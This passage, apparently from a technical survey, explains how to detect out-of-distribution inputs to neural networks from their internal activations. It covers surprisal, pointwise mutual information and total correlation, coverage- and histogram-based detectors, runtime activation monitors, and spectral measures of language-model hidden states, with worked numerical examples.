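Van de Cruys compares pointwise total correlation with another extension of PMI, specific interaction information, which for three variables equals the sum of the three pairwise PMIs minus the pointwise total correlation. Van de Cruys used each measure to rank combinations of subject, verb and object in a 500-million-word Dutch corpus. The rankings agreed only weakly (Kendall's τ = 0.21), so the choice of extension can change the results considerably. For detection, there is a good reason to prefer total correlation.

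### Two halves of one log density

Write the definition of pointwise total correlation as a difference of logarithms:

t(a) = log p(a) − Σ log p(aᵢ).

The first term is minus the surprisal of the whole activation vector, and the sum adds back the surprisals of the separate neurons. Rearranging gives

h(a) = Σ h(aᵢ) − t(a).

The surprisal of the whole vector therefore equals the sum of the neurons' surprisals minus their pointwise total correlation. *JIDT* lists this relation in its table of single-observation measures. Averaging the relation over ID inputs gives the definition of total correlation.

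Per-input entropy and per-input MI, which Bansal and colleagues suggested as two signals, are thus the two terms of one log density. A detector that weighted them equally and with opposite signs would score inputs by the probability density of their activations. High surprisal and low pointwise total correlation both count as evidence that an input is unusual, so adding the two instead of subtracting would make them offset each other.

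A copula describes how variables depend on one another, ignoring their individual distributions. The copula density here is the joint density of the activations after each is replaced with its percentile among ID activations of the same neuron. The joint density of the original activations is the copula density multiplied by the neurons' separate densities, so t(a) is the logarithm of the copula density. Ma and Sun (2008), in *Mutual information is copula entropy*, proved the averaged version of this, that the information shared by the variables equals minus the entropy of their copula.

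Therefore, t(a) depends only on the percentiles. Doubling all of a neuron's activations, or taking their logarithm if they are all positive, leaves t(a) unchanged. The neurons' separate densities contain everything else. The surprisals measure how rare each activation is by itself, while t(a) measures how well the activations fit together.

*Copula-based anomaly scoring and localization for large-scale, high-dimensional continuous data* (Horváth, Kovács and colleagues, 2019) builds an anomaly detector on this factorisation and applies it to performance measurements from a mobile phone network. Estimating the joint density of many variables directly is intractable, so the method links all the variables in the tree with the highest total MI and models only the linked pairs, each with a copula. Under this approximation, t(a) is the sum of the PMIs along the tree. A layer of 768 neurons would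 require modelling 767 pairs instead of about 295,000. The method also identifies which pairs make an observation unusual. But a tree represents only pairwise links, so it can't capture the three-way dependence of A, B and E.

In *Neural Methods for Point-wise Dependency Estimation*, Tsai, Zhao and colleagues (2020) avoid estimating densities by training a classifier to distinguish genuine pairs of values from pairs whose members were drawn separately. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's log odds that a pair is genuine equal the PMI.

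A good estimate of MI does not guarantee good estimates of PMI. In *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) argue from experiments that neural estimators trained to approximate MI can recover the overall distribution of PMI values without reliably giving the right value to each point. That may be good enough for measuring MI over a dataset, but a detector depends on the individual values.

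### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose two neurons' activations on ID inputs follow a normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ = 0.9. Activations can be negative if we record them before the ReLU. All figures in this example are in nats.

The surprisal of one activation is

h(a) = ½ ln(2π) + a²/2 ≈ 0.919 + a²/2,

and the PMI of a pair is

i(a,b) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) + (a² + b²)/2 − (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (2(1 − ρ²)).

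The first term of the PMI is 0.830, which is also the MI of the two neurons.

At both (2, 2) and (2, −2), each activation is two standard deviations from its mean, so its surprisal is 0.919 + 2, and the two surprisals add up to 5.84. The PMI is 0.830 + 4 − 0.8/0.38 = 2.73 at (2, 2) and 0.830 + 4 − 15.2/0.38 = −35.17 at (2, −2). It differs this much because neurons with a correlation of 0.9 often rise together but almost never move this far in opposite directions.

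The table adds other inputs. The last column gives the surprisal of the pair, which is the sum of the separate surprisals minus the PMI. The bottom row gives the threshold at which each score would reject 5% of ID inputs.

| Activations | Sum of surprisals | PMI | Surprisal of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.84 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| (2, 2) | 5.84 | 2.73 | 3.11 |
| (2, −2) | 5.84 | −35.17 | 41.01 |
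| (1, −1) | 2.84 | −8.17 | 11.01 |
| (5, 5) | 26.84 | 12.67 | 14.17 |
| (5, 3.13) | 19.24 | 0.79 | 18.45 |
| Average over ID inputs | 2.84 | 0.83 | 2.01 |
| Reject if | above 5.5 | below −0.6 | above 4.0 |

The separate surprisals don't show that (1, −1) is a very unusual combination of activations. Each activation is only one standard deviation from its mean, and the surprisals add up to exactly the ID average. Czyż and colleagues proved that the PMI of two normal variables has a variance of ρ², so its standard deviation here is 0.9, and this input's PMI of −8.17 is ten standard deviations below the mean.

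PMI fails at (5, 5). Both activations are far outside the usual range, but they match, so the PMI is 12.67. A detector that treats high PMI as a sign of an ID input would score this outlier as more in-distribution than almost any genuine ID input. The problem gets worse further out, because the PMI at (a, a) is 0.83 + 0.47a², which grows without limit. The sum of surprisals detects the outlier easily.

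Rejecting unusually high PMI as well as unusually low PMI would catch (5, 5) but not (5, 3.13), where the effects of distance and disagreement almost cancel and the PMI is close to its average. In this example, the same happens at any distance from the centre along the line through (5, 3.13).

The sum of surprisals can also raise false alarms. It exceeds its threshold at (2, 2), although that pair is not especially rare. When two neurons usually rise together, one high activation makes the other much less surprising, so adding their separate surprisals counts much of the same evidence twice. Subtracting the PMI corrects for this. The double counting could be much more severe in a layer with many correlated neurons.

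The surprisal of the pair gives the right answer in every row. In this example it equals a constant plus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations. However, we knew the true distribution, and real activations may not be normal. Horváth and colleagues warn that normal densities fall off too quickly to describe the extreme values where most anomalies occur. If a neuron's activations have heavier tails, a value of 5 may be much less unusual.

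Raw surprisals also need calibration before anyone can interpret them. With 768 neurons like these, even an average ID input would have separate surprisals that add up to about 1,090 nats. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) instead uses a score called rarity, which is minus the log of the probability that an observation's density is as low as this one's or lower. For the two correlated neurons, the rarity at (2, 2) is 2.11 nats, which means about 12% of ID inputs are at least as unusual. At (5, 5), it is 13.16 nats, which corresponds to about two ID inputs in a million.

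Rarities can't simply be added up. Suppose two independent neurons each have an activation in their rarest 5%. Each has a rarity of 3.0 nats, and the sum of 6.0 would correspond to a 1-in-400 event. But two rarities can add up to at least 6.0 in many other ways, and the correct probability is about 1 in 57. Without this correction, a system with many components would nearly always appear anomalous.

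The separate surprisals can detect neurons whose activations are outside their usual range, and pointwise total correlation can detect familiar activations in unfamiliar combinations. Neither can detect an OOD input whose activations match those of ID inputs in both respects. A red letter "A" may be an example for a network that has learned to classify digits only by colour.

### Four different quantities

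"The entropy of an input's activations" and "the mutual information of its activations" can mean things other than surprisal and PMI. One other kind of entropy measures how evenly activity is spread across the neurons for one input. If the activations are non-negative, dividing each by their total gives the probabilities used to calculate this entropy. Four neurons with activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1 then have an entropy of 2 bits, while activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have an entropy of zero.

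This calculation uses no training data, so it does not measure rarity. An even spread across the four neurons always has the maximum entropy, but it is unusual if every ID input activates just one neuron and ordinary if every ID input activates all four evenly. The entropy also stays the same if the activations are shuffled among the neurons, so it can't show that the wrong neuron is active.

Mutual information can also be between the activations and something outside them, such as the label y. The pointwise value is then log [p(y|a)/p(y)], which is high if the activations a make that label much more likely than it was without them. This differs from the PMI between neurons, because two neurons can depend strongly on each other and still provide no information about the label.

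| Quantity | Typical calculation for one input | What it requires | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity against training data | Surprisal of each activation, or of the whole vector | Densities estimated from ID activations | How seldom ID inputs produce such activations |
| Spread within the input's own activations | Entropy of the activations after dividing by their total | Only the input's activations | How evenly activity is shared among neurons |
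| Dependence between neurons | PMI of a pair, or pointwise total correlation of a layer | Joint and separate densities estimated from ID activations | How well the activations fit together |
| Dependence between activations and something else | Pointwise MI with the label, the weights or the input, or an average of it if that variable is unknown | A probability model linking the activations to that variable | How much the activations reveal about that variable |

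## Per-input entropy: rare activations and the spread of activations

The simplest way to estimate the probabilities needed for surprisal is to build a histogram of each neuron's activations, as Bansal and colleagues did to measure entropy. Suppose each histogram covers S training images. If neuron i's activation for a new input falls in a bin that holds nᵢ of those images, its surprisal is −log₂(nᵢ/S). The input's score is the sum of the surprisals over all neurons, and a high score suggests that the input is OOD.

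### The problem of empty bins

If a neuron's activation falls in a bin with no training images, its estimated probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite, which makes the input's score infinite however ordinary the other neurons' activations are. Suppose a layer has 512 independent neurons, and an ID image has a 1-in-1,000 chance of landing in an empty bin on each one. About 40% of ID images will then get an infinite score. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images has to accept infinite scores, so it accepts every input.

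The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number δ to every count:

p = (n + δ) / (S + δM).

Suppose there are 1,000 training images and 50 bins. The baseline is an input whose activations all fall in bins holding 100 training images each. Input X differs from the baseline in one neuron, whose activation falls in an empty bin. Input Y differs in three neurons, whose activations fall in bins holding 10 images each. The table shows how far each input's score exceeds the baseline.

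| δ | Extra surprisal of X (bits) | Extra surprisal of Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 13.3 | 10.0 |

Y looks more unusual than X when δ is 1, but less unusual when δ is 0.01. The training images show that activations in the empty bin are rare, but not how rare, so the ranking depends on a choice of δ that the data don't determine.

Fitting a smooth curve to each neuron's activations also avoids infinite scores. With a normal curve, surprisal rises with the number of standard deviations between the activation and the neuron's mean, a measure that *Finding NeMo* also uses. The curve's shape, rather than δ, then determines the probabilities of activations that no training image produced. Those probabilities may be badly wrong for a ReLU neuron that is off for most images and occasionally very active.

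### Neuron activation coverage

Neuron activation coverage (NAC), the method of Liu and colleagues, also keeps a histogram for each neuron, but it caps the counts instead of taking their logarithms. It works as follows:

1. Convert each neuron's activation z into a "neuron state" between 0 and 1, which also reflects the neuron's influence on the output.
2. Build a histogram of each neuron's states over some of the training images.
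3. For a new input, find the number of training images n in the bin containing the neuron's state, and calculate the coverage, min(n/O*, 1). Here O* is the count at which a bin earns full coverage.
4. Average the coverage over all neurons in the layer.
5. Add up the averages of the chosen layers, and treat the input as OOD if the total is below a threshold.

The state in step 1 is

ẑ = σ(α · z · ∂D/∂z).

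D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's output probabilities. It is zero when every class has the same probability and grows as the network becomes more confident. The gradient ∂D/∂z therefore measures how much a small increase in the activation would raise the network's confidence. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps the product to a value between 0 and 1, and α controls how steep the function is.

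With C classes, the gradient works out as

∂D/∂z = Σ (∂g_c/∂z)(p_c − 1/C),

where g_c is the logit of class c and p_c its probability. Take the street sign that a classifier labels "dog" with logits of 6, 3 and 1 for dog, cat and horse. Suppose a neuron in the penultimate layer has an activation of 3, and its weights for the three classes are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The gradient is 0.33, its product with the activation is 0.99, and with α = 1 the state is 0.73. If the three classes had equal probabilities, the gradient would be zero and the state would be 0.5, whatever the activation. A neuron's state therefore depends on the network's confidence as well as on its own activation.

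A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each set of weights produces a map of activations, called a channel. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nac*, an implementation in the pytorch-ood library of detectors, averages the activations in each channel before building the histograms, so each channel counts as one neuron.

### Capping compared with taking logarithms

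For the last block of layers in a CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues set O* to 50. A bin with 50 or more training images then gives full coverage, a bin with 10 gives 0.2, and an empty bin gives zero. No smoothing is necessary, and one neuron in a layer of 512 can lower the layer's average by at most 1/512.

Surprisal depends on ratios, so halving a bin's count adds one bit whether the count falls from 400 to 200 or from 2 to 1. Coverage doesn't change in the first case and falls by only 0.02 in the second. A score based on coverage is therefore close to a count of the neurons in thinly populated bins, so it suits a detector that should respond to many slightly odd neurons rather than to one extreme neuron.

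The choice of the cap, O*, is also partly arbitrary and can reverse a ranking, just as the choice of δ can. With O* = 50, input X loses one neuron's worth of coverage and input Y loses 2.4, so Y looks more unusual. With O* = 10, Y loses nothing and X looks more unusual. However, no choice of O* lets a single neuron dominate the score.

Coverage also isn't a log probability, so its average over ID inputs isn't the Shannon entropy. If the counts never reach the cap, coverage is proportional to the probability of the bin, and its average over ID inputs is proportional to Σp², the chance that two random ID inputs land in the same bin. This seems to happen in one published setting, where Liu and colleagues used 1,000 training images for their ImageNet ResNet-50 but set the cap O* to 5,000 in the first block. No bin could reach that cap if each image counts once per neuron.

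### Which parts of neuron activation coverage matter

Liu and colleagues tested the gradient by removing parts of the neuron state. On ImageNet, using only the last block, the full state gave an AUROC of 94.6%. Used alone, raw activations gave 89.4%, the network's confidence term (p_c − 1/C) 81.0%, and the gradients of the logits 64.1%. No pair of parts exceeded 89.5%.

The 89.4% figure is more relevant to whether rare activations reveal OOD inputs, because the full state also draws on the network's output. It is still far above guessing. Liu and colleagues also plotted average coverage, which was generally lower for OOD images than for ID images. This is some evidence that OOD images tended to produce rarer activations in this network, a direction the memorization experiments left open.

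They then varied the other settings on CIFAR-10, again using only the last block. The cap is written here as r, the probability density needed for full coverage.

| Setting | Values tried | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness α | 1; 10; 100; 500; 1,000 | 85.5; 92.1; 93.2; 86.0; 54.7 |
| Cap r | 0.1; 0.5; 1; 5; 50 | 91.5; 92.8; 93.2; 92.2; 90.4 |
| Number of bins M | 10; 50; 100; 500; 1,000 | 91.8; 93.2; 93.1; 91.1; 89.7 |

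The cap and the number of bins have moderate effects. With 1,000 bins and 1,000 training images, the average bin holds one image, so the counts predictably become less useful. The steepness, α, matters far more. A shallow curve puts most states close to 0.5, where they share a few bins, and a very steep one pushes them towards 0 or 1. At α = 1,000 the detector was barely better than guessing.

Adding layers helped much more on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Using all four blocks instead of only the last raised the AUROC from 93.2% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.6% to 95.3% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the last block alone reached only 58.4%. Adding the third block raised this to 85.3%, and adding the other two raised it to 87.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the greater number of neurons, but the large gain from the third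 block suggests that the choice of neurons also matters.

Weighting the blocks differently raised the CIFAR-10 figure further, to 95.8%. The best weights found by random search were 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, from the first block to the last. Liu and colleagues comment that larger weights on deeper layers often worked better, although here the third block has the largest weight and the first and last are equal.

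The histograms need little data. With 1% of the CIFAR training images, about 500, the detector performed about as well as with all 50,000. This makes sense because each histogram describes only one neuron, so there is no need to estimate a joint density over hundreds of neurons.

A more serious practical concern is that Liu and colleagues tuned the settings α, M and O* for each block on validation sets that included OOD images, such as 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks. The selected values of α ranged from 0.001 to 1,000 within a single CIFAR-10 network. A poor value can make the detector little better than guessing, so an operator who has only ID data for tuning may not achieve the published accuracy.

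### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, estimated the surprisal of a layer's whole activation vector. Their aim was to choose informative inputs for testing software. They place a small Gaussian bump, called a kernel, on the activation vector of each training image in the predicted class, and average the bumps to estimate the density:

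f(a) = (1/S) Σ K(a − aᵢ).

The score, −log f(a), estimates the joint surprisal h(a), so in principle it reflects how the neurons depend on each other. Kim and colleagues drop neurons whose activations hardly vary and use one layer at a time, because the calculation becomes numerically infeasible with all the neurons in a network. The kernel width plays much the same role as δ. Far from the training data, the kernel centred on the nearest training vector contributes nearly all of the density, so the score is roughly the squared distance to that vector divided by twice the squared kernel width, plus a constant.

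Kim and colleagues tested the score mostly on adversarial examples, which are ordinary images with tiny changes designed to make a network fail. For their MNIST network, the three earlier layers they tried gave an AUROC of at least 94% against each of five attacks. The last hidden layer gave only 38.0% against one of them, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because those adversarial images were less surprising than genuine test images. Another score reached 99.1% there. It divides the distance from the input's activation vector to the nearest training vector of the same class by the distance from that training vector to the nearest vector of another class. Surprisal may therefore have failed in this layer more because of the density estimate than because the activations lacked information.

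In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained the same MNIST architecture 100 times. The surprisal score averaged an AUROC of 92% on adversarial images and 78% on images with realistic corruptions such as changed contrast, a form of covariate shift. On adversarial images, it ranged from 88% to 96% across training runs that differed only in their randomness. The kernel width affected both the average and this variation. The distance-based score was more stable and performed better on both kinds of image. *MetaSel* (2025), a method for selecting test inputs, uses both scores as baselines, along with a version based on Mahalanobis distance.

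### Activation histograms

*HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) builds a histogram for each input instead of for each neuron. It multiplies every activation entering a layer by each of its outgoing weights, takes absolute values, and counts how many of these products fall in each bin. The histogram doesn't record which connection produced which value. The method averages the histograms of the training images in each class, then scores a new input by the Wasserstein distance between its histogram and the average for its predicted class. This distance measures how much of one histogram would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.

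Mondal and Sundaramoorthi discard products close to zero, because a ReLU layer produces so many zeros that they would dominate the histogram. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, keeping the near-zero products in the last convolutional layer raised the average FPR95 from 0.03% to 23%. Using a convolutional layer as well as the final layer raised the AUROC from 67% to 93% when a small network trained on eight CIFAR-10 classes had to reject the other two, deer and ships. Using only some of the channels saved time and sometimes improved detection slightly.

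The 0.03% figure is probably too optimistic, because Mondal and Sundaramoorthi chose the cut-off for near-zero products by its average performance on the same OOD datasets they used for their main results. A fair test would use OOD datasets that were not used to choose the cut-off.

### On–off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka reduce each ReLU neuron to one bit, on or off. For each class, they store the patterns that correctly classified training images produce in a chosen layer, then add every pattern within a set Hamming distance (the number of differing bits) of a stored one. These patterns form the class's "comfort zone", and the monitor flags an input whose pattern lies outside the zone of its predicted class.

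Because the monitor stores whole patterns, it can detect combinations that separate histograms miss. Neuron E is on whenever exactly one of the neurons A and B is on. The pattern in which all three are on never occurs in the ID photographs, so a monitor with an allowed distance of zero flags it. But this pattern differs by only one bit from a stored pattern in which A and B are on and E is off, so a monitor with an allowed distance of one accepts it. An allowed distance of zero is hardly practical in a large layer, though, because few new ID images would match a stored pattern exactly.

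One bit per neuron also discards how active the neuron is. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes an extension with two bits per neuron, which distinguishes four ranges of activation. The Hamming distance, the number of differing bits, then no longer shows how far apart two activations are. The survey also covers monitors that set the on–off boundary at a percentile of each neuron's activations, and others that store each neuron's range. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still uses on–off patterns to group inputs that activate nearly the same neurons.

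### Spread across the channels of one image

*EOOD*, by Yang and colleagues, measures the spread of a single input's activations, using the channels of a convolutional network. Such a network is a series of blocks, each of which turns one set of channels into another.

For a single image, Yang and colleagues treat the channels in a block's output as if they were samples from a probability distribution. If there are c channels, and each map contains d activations, the image supplies c points in a d-dimensional space. They estimate the entropy H from the distances between neighbouring points. The standard estimator of this type is

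H ≈ ψ(c) − ψ(k) + (d/c) Σ ln(2εᵢ),

where εᵢ is the distance from channel i's map to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other maps, and ψ is the digamma function from the mutual information estimator described earlier. If the maps are very different from one another, the distances are large and so is the entropy.

The score is the conditional entropy of one block's output B₁ given the next block's output B₂:

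H(B₁ | B₂) = H(B₁, B₂) − H(B₂).

Yang and colleagues estimate the joint entropy H(B₁, B₂) by concatenating the outputs of the two blocks. They interpret a high value as a large change in information between the blocks, and their decision rule classifies images with high values as ID. They argue that information must flow differently for OOD images because the network was trained only on ID images. That argument doesn't imply that OOD images should have lower values rather than higher ones.

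To choose a block without using any OOD data, Yang and colleagues cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, which keeps the local textures but destroys the overall layout. They calculate the conditional entropy of the original and shuffled versions at every block and take the absolute difference for each image. They then choose the block with the highest ratio of the average difference to the largest difference.

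This ratio is an odd measure of separation because it ignores the direction and overall scale of the differences. Suppose shuffling raises the conditional entropy of one image by 1 bit and lowers that of another by 1 bit. Both absolute differences are 1, so the ratio has its maximum value of 1, but no threshold would consistently separate originals from shuffled images. The ratio would also be 1 if every difference were a thousandth of a bit.

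Nevertheless, in both networks for which Yang and colleagues report a full comparison, the ratio was highest at the block that best detected real OOD images. This was the 10th of 12 blocks in a CIFAR-10 network and the 12th of 16 in an ImageNet network. Neither was the last block, although many detectors rely on the final features. In the CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was still highest at the 10th block when the puzzle was changed to 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 pieces.

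### What the channel entropy describes

Entropy is defined for a distribution, and it is unclear what distribution the channels of one image come from. Each channel has its own weights, so one might respond to fur and another to vertical edges, and the same channels are present for every image, so they are not independent draws. The most natural interpretation is that a channel is picked at random and the entropy measures how unpredictable its map is, which reflects how varied the maps are for this image. Bansal and colleagues' activation entropy instead measures how one neuron varies between images, and averaging this per-image entropy over a dataset wouldn't recover their measure.

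The joint entropy requires pairs of maps, and if concatenation pairs channels by their position in the list, many of the pairs are arbitrary. In a network without shortcut connections between blocks, such as the VGG networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments, channel 5 of one block has no special relationship with channel 5 of the next. Renumbering one block's channels, and rearranging the weights to match, would not affect any classification but could change the score.

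The score also depends on how strong the activations are. Doubling all activations doubles every distance, which adds d bits to the entropy of maps with d activations. If the maps in the earlier block are 8 × 8, doubling the activations in both blocks raises the conditional entropy by 64 bits. An image that activates the network weakly would therefore get a low score and look OOD, even if its maps were as varied as usual relative to their scale. Rescaling each image's activations to the same overall strength before computing the score would show how much of EOOD's performance comes from variety.

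The score may still detect OOD images, since thresholding works with any per-image number that differs reliably between ID and OOD inputs. But its success is weak evidence for the proposal about activation entropy, because the score measures something else.

### Peaks within a channel

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks at the spread of activations within each channel. Many convolutional networks use global pooling, which replaces each channel's map with its average before the final linear step. This discards where and how sharply the channel responded. For example, in a map with 49 positions, a dog's ear might produce an activation of 49 at one position and zero everywhere else, while a photograph of gravel might produce an activation of 1 everywhere. Both maps average 1, so they are identical after pooling.

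For each channel, Wan and colleagues divide the largest activation by the average activation plus a small constant, then square the result. They average these values over all channels to get the score, and a high score means ID. With their constant of 1, the ear contributes (49/2)², or about 600, and the gravel contributes (1/2)², or 0.25. They reason that a trained channel detects a particular pattern from the training data, so an ID image containing that pattern should produce a strong response in a few places, while an OOD image should usually produce only weak noise.

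The ratio has an exact connection to entropy if we leave out the constant. Divide each activation in a map with n positions by the map's total, so that the results add up to one like probabilities, and let q be the largest of them. The largest activation divided by the average is then nq, and

log₂(max/mean) = log₂ n − (−log₂ q).

The term −log₂ q is the min-entropy, a form of entropy that depends only on the most probable outcome. It is 0 bits for the ear and 5.6 bits for the gravel. A high ratio therefore means a low min-entropy, so concentrated activations indicate an ID image under this score. This is compatible with EOOD's rule that high entropy means ID, because a network's channels can each have a sharp peak and still differ greatly from one another.

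Wan and colleagues compared the activations produced by CIFAR-10 images and photographs of places at four points in a network. Early in the network, the two sets had similar combinations of largest and average activations. Early channels detect simple features such as edges, which occur in almost any photograph. The two sets became easier to separate with depth, and the separation was clearest just before the final pooling.

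The score needs no record of training activations, but Wan and colleagues designed it to supplement other detectors. They multiply it by a score based on the network's output and choose the relative weights using ID images with added noise and blur, so tuning doesn't require real OOD images. On ImageNet, the gains over one common output score were largest for a dataset of textures, as we would expect if textures fill an image evenly and produce flat maps. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, Wan and colleagues use the largest attention weight that a summary token in the last block gives to any other token. This weight doesn't need to be divided by the average, because attention weights always sum to one.

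### Hidden states of language models

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for each token, roughly a word or part of one, so a single prompt supplies many vectors from the same layer. A common measure of how these vectors spread through the space of activations is spectral entropy. The eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum gives proportions, and the entropy of these proportions measures how evenly the variance is spread across the directions.

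*EigenTrack* (2025) tracks such spectral features while a model generates text. Sequences containing hallucinations (plausible but false statements) had flatter spectra and higher entropy than factual ones. Their spectra were closer to those of completely random activations, and the difference appeared early in the text. The sum of the largest eigenvalues was also higher in the hallucinated sequences. Greater concentration in a few directions would by itself lower the entropy, so the remaining variance must have been spread more evenly. *EigenTrack* presents these features as indicators of OOD behaviour as well as hallucination.

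*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) applies a related measure to models that call external tools, such as a search engine. It treats the model's attention pattern as a network linking the tokens, and uses entropy to measure how evenly the energy of the hidden states is spread across that network's basic modes. Hallucinated tool calls tended to have higher entropy, but the strength of the signal depended on the model. A single spectral feature caught 98.2% of the hallucinations in a Llama model and 78.0% in a smaller Qwen model. Since errors and OOD inputs don't always coincide, these results don't show that the measure would detect OOD prompts.

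## Per-input mutual information between neurons

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) can reveal unusual combinations of activations that the surprisals of individual neurons miss, so a detector could estimate PMI for pairs of neurons and treat low values as evidence that an input is out of distribution. PMI is hard to estimate because a layer has many pairs of neurons, and the unusual combinations that matter most have the fewest training examples.

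### Three ways to estimate the PMI of a new input

The simplest estimator is a two-dimensional histogram. It divides the range of each neuron into bins and counts how many of the S training images fall in each cell of the resulting grid. Suppose a new input falls in a bin with n_A images on neuron A and a bin with n_B images on neuron B, and n_AB images fall in both. Then

i(a;b) ≈ log₂ [ S × n_AB / (n_A × n_B) ].

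If one neuron's bin holds 40 of 1,000 training images and the other neuron's bin holds 50, the cell for both bins would hold two images on average if the neurons were independent. If the cell holds eight, the PMI is 2 bits. If it holds none, the PMI is minus infinity, even though independent neurons would leave the cell empty about one time in eight.

Most cells of a fine grid are empty, while a 10 by 10 grid averages ten images per cell but blurs the relationship between the neurons. Larger training sets help only slowly. Györfi, Kontorovich and Weiss (2021), in *Tree density estimation*, obtain their error bound with a bin width proportional to n^(−1/4) for n training inputs, so halving the width takes 16 times as much data. *Forest Density Estimation* (2010) replaces the bins with a two-dimensional bump around each training point, which smooths the counts but makes the result depend on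 the width of the bumps.

The estimator that Bansal and colleagues used for MI offers another route, since it averages one term per input. *JIDT* uses that term by itself as the PMI of a single observation. For a new input, n_A and n_B are the numbers of training images closer to it on each neuron alone than its k-th nearest neighbour is on both, and

i(a;b) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(S) − ψ(n_A + 1) − ψ(n_B + 1).

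The neighbourhood expands until it contains k images, so it is never empty. But neither count can exceed S, so the estimate can't fall below ψ(k) − ψ(S), which is about −6 nats for k = 3 and 1,000 images. For the two neurons with a correlation of 0.9, the true PMI is −8.2 nats at (1, −1) and −35.2 nats at (2, −2), but the estimator would typically give about −3.5 and −3.9. At (20, −20) it would still give about −3.9, because the search expands until it reaches the same cluster of training images. All three inputs would fall below the threshold of −0.6, but the estimate barely distinguishes mild from extreme disagreement. However, no single pair can dominate a sum of such terms.

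Kraskov and colleagues also give a version for many variables, which could in principle estimate the pointwise total correlation of a whole layer. It would be of little use for 512 neurons, because its neighbourhoods would hardly be local. If the neurons were independent, a neighbourhood containing three of 1,000 images would have to cover about 99% of the images on each neuron.

*Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (Gowri, Lun and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly the two-variable estimator fails as each variable gains dimensions. The two variables shared 1 bit of information through one pair of dimensions, and the other dimensions were irrelevant. With 13 or more dimensions per variable, the estimator never came within 0.1 bits of the true value, even with 10,000 samples.

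Their remedy is to train small networks that compress each variable to eight numbers, chosen to help reconstruct both variables, and to apply the estimator to those numbers. This gave stable estimates for variables with up to 5,000 dimensions, provided that the dependence between them involved only a few of those dimensions. The same approach could estimate the PMI between two whole layers, but a compression learned from ID images might discard the features that make an OOD image unusual.

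The remaining option is to train a critic, a network that takes both activations and outputs an estimate of their PMI. For example, Tsai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish genuine pairs from shuffled ones. They also propose fitting the ratio p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) by least squares, which is more numerically stable because it avoids logarithms and exponentials.

Some other training objectives work for estimating MI but are unsuitable for a detector. Czyż and colleagues explain that the Donsker–Varadhan objective determines PMI only up to a constant, which a detector can handle by shifting its threshold. InfoNCE, another common objective, determines PMI only up to an arbitrary function of one of the two variables, so comparing an InfoNCE critic's outputs for two inputs may not show which has the higher PMI.

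Czyż and colleagues found some critics unreliable at individual points even though their estimates of mutual information were close, between 0.32 and 0.35 nats against a true value of 0.36. They suggest that such critics may fail to learn pointwise mutual information where data are sparse. Out-of-distribution inputs are likely to fall in those regions.

A single critic could cover a whole layer by learning to distinguish real activation vectors from vectors in which each neuron's activation comes from a different training image. Its ideal log odds would equal the pointwise total correlation. However, 512 correlated neurons would make the two groups very easy to tell apart, and once the critic was nearly always right, training would do little to correct its log odds. An OOD input might also resemble neither group, and the critic would then be judging an input unlike its training data, just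 like the classifier it is supposed to protect.

### Why adding up every pair goes wrong

The double counting seen with three identical neurons is far worse in larger layers. A layer of N neurons has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 512 neurons make 130,816 pairs. If all 512 are copies of one neuron that is on for half of the images, their total correlation is 511 bits, but their pairwise MIs add up to 130,816 bits, 256 times as much.

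The sum over pairs overcounts more for larger groups of similar neurons, so rescaling the threshold cannot correct it. Suppose 100 identical neurons respond to grass and ten identical neurons respond to hooves, with each neuron on for half of the images. The total correlations of the two groups are 99 bits and 9 bits, a ratio of 11 to 1, but the groups have 4,950 pairs and 45 pairs, a ratio of 110 to 1. The sum over pairs therefore gives the grass group ten times too much weight relative to the hoof group, and slight noise among the grass neurons could hide a serious mismatch among the hoof neurons.

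Estimation errors also add up across pairs. A histogram of two independent neurons will show some dependence by chance, and *JIDT* gives the approximate distribution of this error. With 10 bins per neuron and 1,000 images, the estimated MI averages 81/2,000, or about 0.04 nats, instead of zero. Over 130,816 pairs, the error totals about 5,300 nats. New ID images won't show the same chance dependence, so the threshold has to come from images that were not used to build the histograms.

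### The Chow–Liu tree

The kind of tree that Horváth and colleagues use for anomaly scoring avoids the double counting. It links all the neurons without forming any loops, which takes exactly N − 1 links, or 511 for 512 neurons. As Györfi and colleagues write it, the density of the activations under a tree is the product of the neurons' separate densities and one ratio p(aᵢ,aⱼ) / (p(aᵢ) p(aⱼ)) for each link. In logarithms,

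log p(a) ≈ Σ log p(aᵢ) + Σ i(aᵢ;aⱼ),

where the second sum covers only the linked pairs.

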